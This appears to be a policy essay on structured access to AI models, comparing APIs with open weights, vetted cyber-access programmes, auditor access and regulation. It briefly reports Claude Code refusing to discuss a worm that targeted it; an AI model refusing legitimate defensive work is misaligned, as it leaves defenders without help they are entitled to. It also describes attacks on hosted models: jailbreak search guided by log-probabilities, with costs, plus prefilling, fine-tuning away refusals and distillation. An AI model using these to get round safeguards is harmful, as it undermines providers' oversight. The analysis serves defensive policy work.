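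Shevlane argues that model weights are both information and a tool. Sharing part of the information doesn't work, because a user either knows too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT was often offensive, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could run the model without restriction, and other users couldn't run it at all. A developer that hosts the model instead can choose which uses and users to allow, and can change those choices later.

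Such a system needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may do what with the model. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. For the second set, Shevlane suggested that developers vet customers' fine-tuning and limit the number of queries.

Hosted interfaces have protected models' weights well but their abilities much less well. No published attack has recovered a whole large model through queries, but researchers have used fine-tuning services to train away refusals, and others have collected models' answers on a huge scale to train their own models.

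### From a line of options to a grid

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders the options for releasing a model from fully closed to fully open. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises the steps in between as staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights. Each step towards openness means giving up some control.

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) warns that describing access as a spectrum can suggest that a model's uses grow steadily with access. The attacks support this warning, since log-probabilities and fine-tuning both count as "API access" but make quite different attacks possible.

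Kembery and Reed's proposed grid of access styles and user groups avoids this problem. They also want developers to commit in advance not to offer any style of access without a clear safety case, and to say when they would withdraw that access. If the evidence is unclear, a developer could first offer the model through a closely monitored API.

Toh and Jain propose that regulators sort models into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. A model would go into the highest tier indicated by its capability, autonomy, field of application, or intended use and safety record. Having regulators assign the tiers would reduce developers' conflicts of interest, but three tiers are too coarse to settle most interface questions, such as whether to return log-probabilities.

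### Objections to controlled access

Structured access gives developers power over who can use the most capable tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes companies helping to decide which defenders get the strongest models. Shevlane argues that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also argues that open weights let people use a model but give them no say in how others use it, and may mostly help those who already have power. For example, employees can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss.

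The second reply is only partly convincing. A small security firm that can download a model has real independence, because it doesn't have to ask a competitor's supplier for permission. The first reply is better, but it depends on governments creating those rules.

Controlled access can also hold back research. Kembery and colleagues point out that safety researchers need substantial access, and that delaying their work now could leave more dangerous future models less well understood. For example, researchers had to read and edit models' internals to discover refusal directions. Developers can reduce this problem by giving researchers special access, but researchers who must apply to a company for access may be reluctant to criticise it.

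The most important objection for security is that controlling access to a model achieves little if a similar one is freely available, because attackers can switch to it. The virology platform did this with requests that Claude refused. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. If gaps of that size persist, controls give months of protection. That could be long enough to patch important software, but is probably too short to prepare for a new biological threat.

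### What each interface choice costs

Removing a feature usually makes one attack harder and leaves the attacker with another. It also takes something from honest users.

| Choice | Attack it makes easier | What attackers can do instead | Who loses from the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning log-probabilities | Guided jailbreak search; with logit bias, recovery of the last layer | Repeated sampling, text-only attacks, or search on an open model | Developers who need confidence scores; researchers |
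| Accepting prefilled answers | Starting the answer with agreement | Invented earlier turns, or an open-weight model | Developers who use prefilling to fix an answer's format |
| Offering fine-tuning | Training away refusals; search guided by the training loss | Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Firms with specialised tasks; speakers of less common languages |
| Loose rate limits | Distillation; large automated searches | Many accounts, or bought transcripts | Customers with heavy workloads |
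| Weak identity checks | Returning after a ban | Forged papers, recruited people or stolen keys | People without suitable documents; people who need anonymity |
| Keeping no data | Splitting an attack into harmless-looking requests | Spreading requests over several providers | Customers with confidential records |
| Showing full reasoning | Distillation; jailbreaks tailored to the model's reasoning | Getting the model to reconstruct its reasoning | Users checking an answer; safety researchers |

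Removing prefilled answers is the easiest of these decisions, because prefilling was a very effective attack and attackers' substitutes for it are weaker. Honest developers can usually get the format they want by asking the model for it.

Whether to restrict fine-tuning is harder to judge. Kembery and colleagues note that restricting it could hurt people who rely on a model in languages it handles poorly. Withdrawing it prevents the most harm when the hosted model is much more capable than the open models an attacker could fine-tune instead. A provider could therefore offer fine-tuning on older models and limit it to vetted customers on newer ones.

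Rate limits work best against a few very busy accounts. A provider facing a campaign spread thinly over thousands of accounts, like Moonshot's, also needs identity checks and stored logs to show which accounts belong together. A hospital with strict confidentiality rules may be unable to let the provider keep such logs. Storing them on the customer's own systems helps, but the provider then relies on the customer to review them.

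Kembery and colleagues warn that releasing a model's internal reasoning could make it easier to jailbreak, and distillers value the reasoning as training material. But outside researchers can use it to look for deception or other bad behaviour. Showing the public a summary and giving approved researchers the full text seems a reasonable compromise, provided the researchers can verify for themselves that the text is complete.

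### Deciding whether to return log-probabilities

Suppose an attacker tries 10,000 changes to a prompt and wants to know whether each one makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. If the service returns the scores of the top 20 tokens and the attacker's target token is among them, one query is enough to test each change.

If the service returns only the score of the token it chose, the attacker can repeat the query until the token they want appears and then read its exact score. For a token with probability *p*, that takes 1/*p* queries on average. With text alone, the attacker must count how often the token appears, and needs roughly 10/*p* queries to notice that *p* has doubled.

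The table gives the cost of the whole search at Fable 5.2's prices, assuming each query has a 200-token prompt and one token of output, and so costs $0.00164. Anthropic doesn't offer log-probabilities, so the figures only illustrate the scale. The calculation also assumes that *p* stays near its starting value. In a successful search, *p* would rise and the cost per step would fall.

| What the service returns | Cost if *p* is 0.01% | Cost if *p* is 1% |
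|---|---|---|
| Scores for the top 20 tokens | $16 | $16 |
| Score of the chosen token only | $164,000 | $1,640 |
| Text only | $1.64 million | $16,400 |

Hiding the list of alternatives therefore makes this attack much more expensive. It also requires millions of near-identical queries, which a provider should notice. But text-only jailbreaks are so cheap to find on Grok 4.5 that hiding scores would add almost no protection to a service like that. On a service with strong classifiers, the scores help an attacker get the model to comply but give no information about the classifiers, which are separate from the model.

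The attack that recovers a model's last layer is a weaker reason to hide the scores, because a provider can block it by removing logit bias instead.

Honest users lose useful information when a provider withholds token probabilities. A company that sorts customers' emails can use them to send doubtful cases to a person. Researchers use them to test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and customers could use them to check that a provider hasn't secretly switched models. For a yes-or-no question, though, the chosen token's probability is nearly sufficient, since a model that gives "yes" a probability of 80% usually gives "no" most of the remaining 20%.

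A sensible default for a public API is thus to return only the chosen token's score and not to offer logit bias. Providers could return scores for more tokens on older models and to vetted customers. Chat users rarely need any scores. If a model reasons before answering, the scores are less useful to both attackers and legitimate users, because they depend on the reasoning the model happened to produce.

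### Weaker filters in return for stronger identity checks

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI is shifting its focus from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities. Anthropic has a similar programme, and both companies relax their cyber safeguards for customers who prove who they are and what work they do.

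Whether this trade reduces risk depends on the number of users *n*, the share who are malicious *m*, and the chance *s* that a malicious user gets past the filters. The expected number who succeed is

*n* × *m* × *s*

Suppose a public service has 10 million users, of whom one in 100,000 is malicious. If 2% of those 100 attackers get past the filters, two succeed. A vetted programme with 20,000 applicants and no filters might attract a much higher share of attackers, say one in 1,000, or 20 people. Its identity checks would have to reject 90% of them to match the public service. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why vetting has to be good, because the people with the most to gain from weaker filters are the most likely to apply.

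| Programme tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed in collaboration with the US government |
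| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research | Organisations |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* allows up to 75 users per organisation in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier. Individuals show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Penetration-testing firms must also supply evidence such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Such evidence is probably harder to fake than an identity document, since intermediaries already recruit real people to pass identity checks.

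Anthropic also addresses stolen keys. In its developer console, the two higher tiers require customers to turn off API keys. Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days and will stop allowing keys on December 15, 2026. All members must accept data retention, except some organisations with an existing exemption.

OpenAI relaxes safeguards on its older models first. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but customers need Red approval to get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval. The relaxed setting is off by default, and customers may not resell it or build it into products for outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, the eligibility checks for individuals cover identity and hardware security keys.

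These protect better than an account check alone, but they don't remove the risk from a dishonest employee or a compromised company. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, which leaves little time for investigation. Filters and log review still matter after approval, and both companies keep some of them.

The restrictions mainly burden people outside large organisations. Individuals can't apply for either company's higher tiers. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Anthropic at first required its testers to keep their findings confidential, then relaxed the rule after critics said it could leave smaller organisations exposed. The filters also block defenders.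 The security site AppSec Santa (2026) describes Claude Code refusing to discuss a worm that targeted it.

Some customers can benefit from a strong model without prompting it freely. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a service that uses Mythos 5 to scan business customers' own code and suggest patches. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the wider arrangement as a way to reduce misuse by limiting direct interaction with the model. This is close to Shevlane's original idea, because the customer gets the tool for one purpose.

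### Why auditors need more access

Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who can only send prompts will miss important failures. With access to internals, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, examine how it reaches an answer, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. They also need other information, such as how the company trained the model and what its own tests found.

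In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, the released model refused biology questions that the fine-tuned version answered well. An auditor limited to ordinary prompts could have wrongly concluded that the released model lacked the knowledge to answer them.

More access for auditors also means more ways for weights to leak. Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that let auditors run white-box tests without receiving the weights, secure sites where auditors can work, and legal duties of confidentiality. Shevlane had proposed a similar arrangement in which a researcher sends the developer an analysis tool and gets back the results. This protects the weights, but the auditor has to trust that the developer ran the tool on the right model.

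Evaluators have gained access since then. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers various versions of GPT-4o over several months before launching it in 2024. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has now placed evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, and that a White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry.

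"Employee-like access" could be a great improvement, because employees see internal discussions and unreleased models. But the phrase doesn't specify a level of technical access, since many employees of an AI company presumably can't compute gradients on its best model or copy its weights. The arrangement will be easier to judge if Anthropic publishes what the evaluators can read, run and change, and whether they can publish criticism without its permission. The company can end the access as long as it remains voluntary.

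### Tests for a release that can't be reversed

A provider can add a classifier to an API after launch, ban an attacker or switch the model off, but none of these measures affects a downloaded copy. Toh and Jain also point out that a safety test of the original model provides little evidence about the safety of derivatives, which other people make by fine-tuning the model, merging it with others or connecting it to tools.

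API and open-weight releases therefore need different tests. For an API, testers should attack the complete service, including its classifiers and account checks, and measure how quickly the provider detects and fixes a failure. For open weights, they should measure what the model can do after expert fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They should also allow for better tools in future, since downloaded copies will still exist then.

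Open weights have large benefits. Users can run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages and keep using it if the developer shuts down. Researchers can repeat experiments on a fixed model. Özcan and colleagues report more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025. They acknowledge that evidence on the economic value of advanced open-weight models is limited, and their figures for economic benefits are for open science and open-source software in general.

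However, nobody can enforce conditions on copies of an openly released model. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence. They favour open release where developers can show that it is safe, and restrictions where there is a credible threat of misuse.

Supporters of open release often argue from marginal risk. They say the relevant quantity is the harm a model adds to what people could already do with other models, books and search engines. If *R* is the expected harm, that is

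*R*(with the release) − *R*(without it)

This is the right comparison for a single decision, because withholding a model protects nobody if ten others at least as good can already be downloaded. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act as models improved.

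The argument goes wrong when developers apply it repeatedly, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each add 5% to dangerous capability, the last is 63% above the starting point (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), though every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues raised this concern about gpt-oss. A regulator could address it by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date as well as with the latest rival.

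Reasoning about marginal risk can also weaken the safeguards on closed services. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, after confirming that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. One such release could therefore lower standards elsewhere.

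### How laws treat different kinds of access

The EU's AI Act starts from a model's capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, whether the developer sells access or publishes the weights. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

The Act's voluntary Code of Practice recognises that monitoring is difficult once weights are public. Özcan and colleagues say the Code encourages open developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users. The Code's commitment to protect weights from theft also reflects a version of the marginal-risk argument, since it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

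Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market, as The Next Web reported. This gives the Commission strong power over an API, but it can't retrieve copies of weights already on people's computers.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 distinguish between kinds of access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The draft would thus mostly affect private transfers of models. It wouldn't stop a foreign company from distilling a Chinese model through its API.

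The United States took nearly the opposite approach in June, when its directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as something to control. Three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would let the government evaluate and block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released, and another, the draft SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside companies.

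Approval before release matters most for open weights, because a later order to withdraw them would achieve little. For an API, ongoing testing and a power to suspend the service could provide much of the same protection. A law that sets one test for "release" would probably be too strict for some hosted models or too weak for downloadable ones.

### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

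Johnson's report conflates this pause with a separate delay in training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, explains that Anthropic put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and the security of its weights. The release pause has no stated length and ends when the classifiers are good enough. Because it applies to "general release", vetted customers could still get access.

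This is structured access applied before launch. Anthropic could have released the models and patched the classifiers later, but a patch doesn't undo an attack or recover answers that a distiller has already collected. Xiaomi's campaign lasted only 20 days, so even a short period of weak protection could do serious harm.

The decision can make sense even though FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, because a safeguard that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. If a successful attack on a new model would do twice as much harm, the safeguards must halve the number of successful attacks just to keep the expected harm the same.

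Anthropic would make the pause more credible by publishing the standard its classifiers must meet. It could state how many hours skilled attackers must spend without finding a universal jailbreak, and let outside testers check the result. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and a power to block deployment when safety hasn't kept up with capability. Until such rules exist, Anthropic decides for itself when its classifiers are good enough, and competitors can still release similar models with weaker classifiers.
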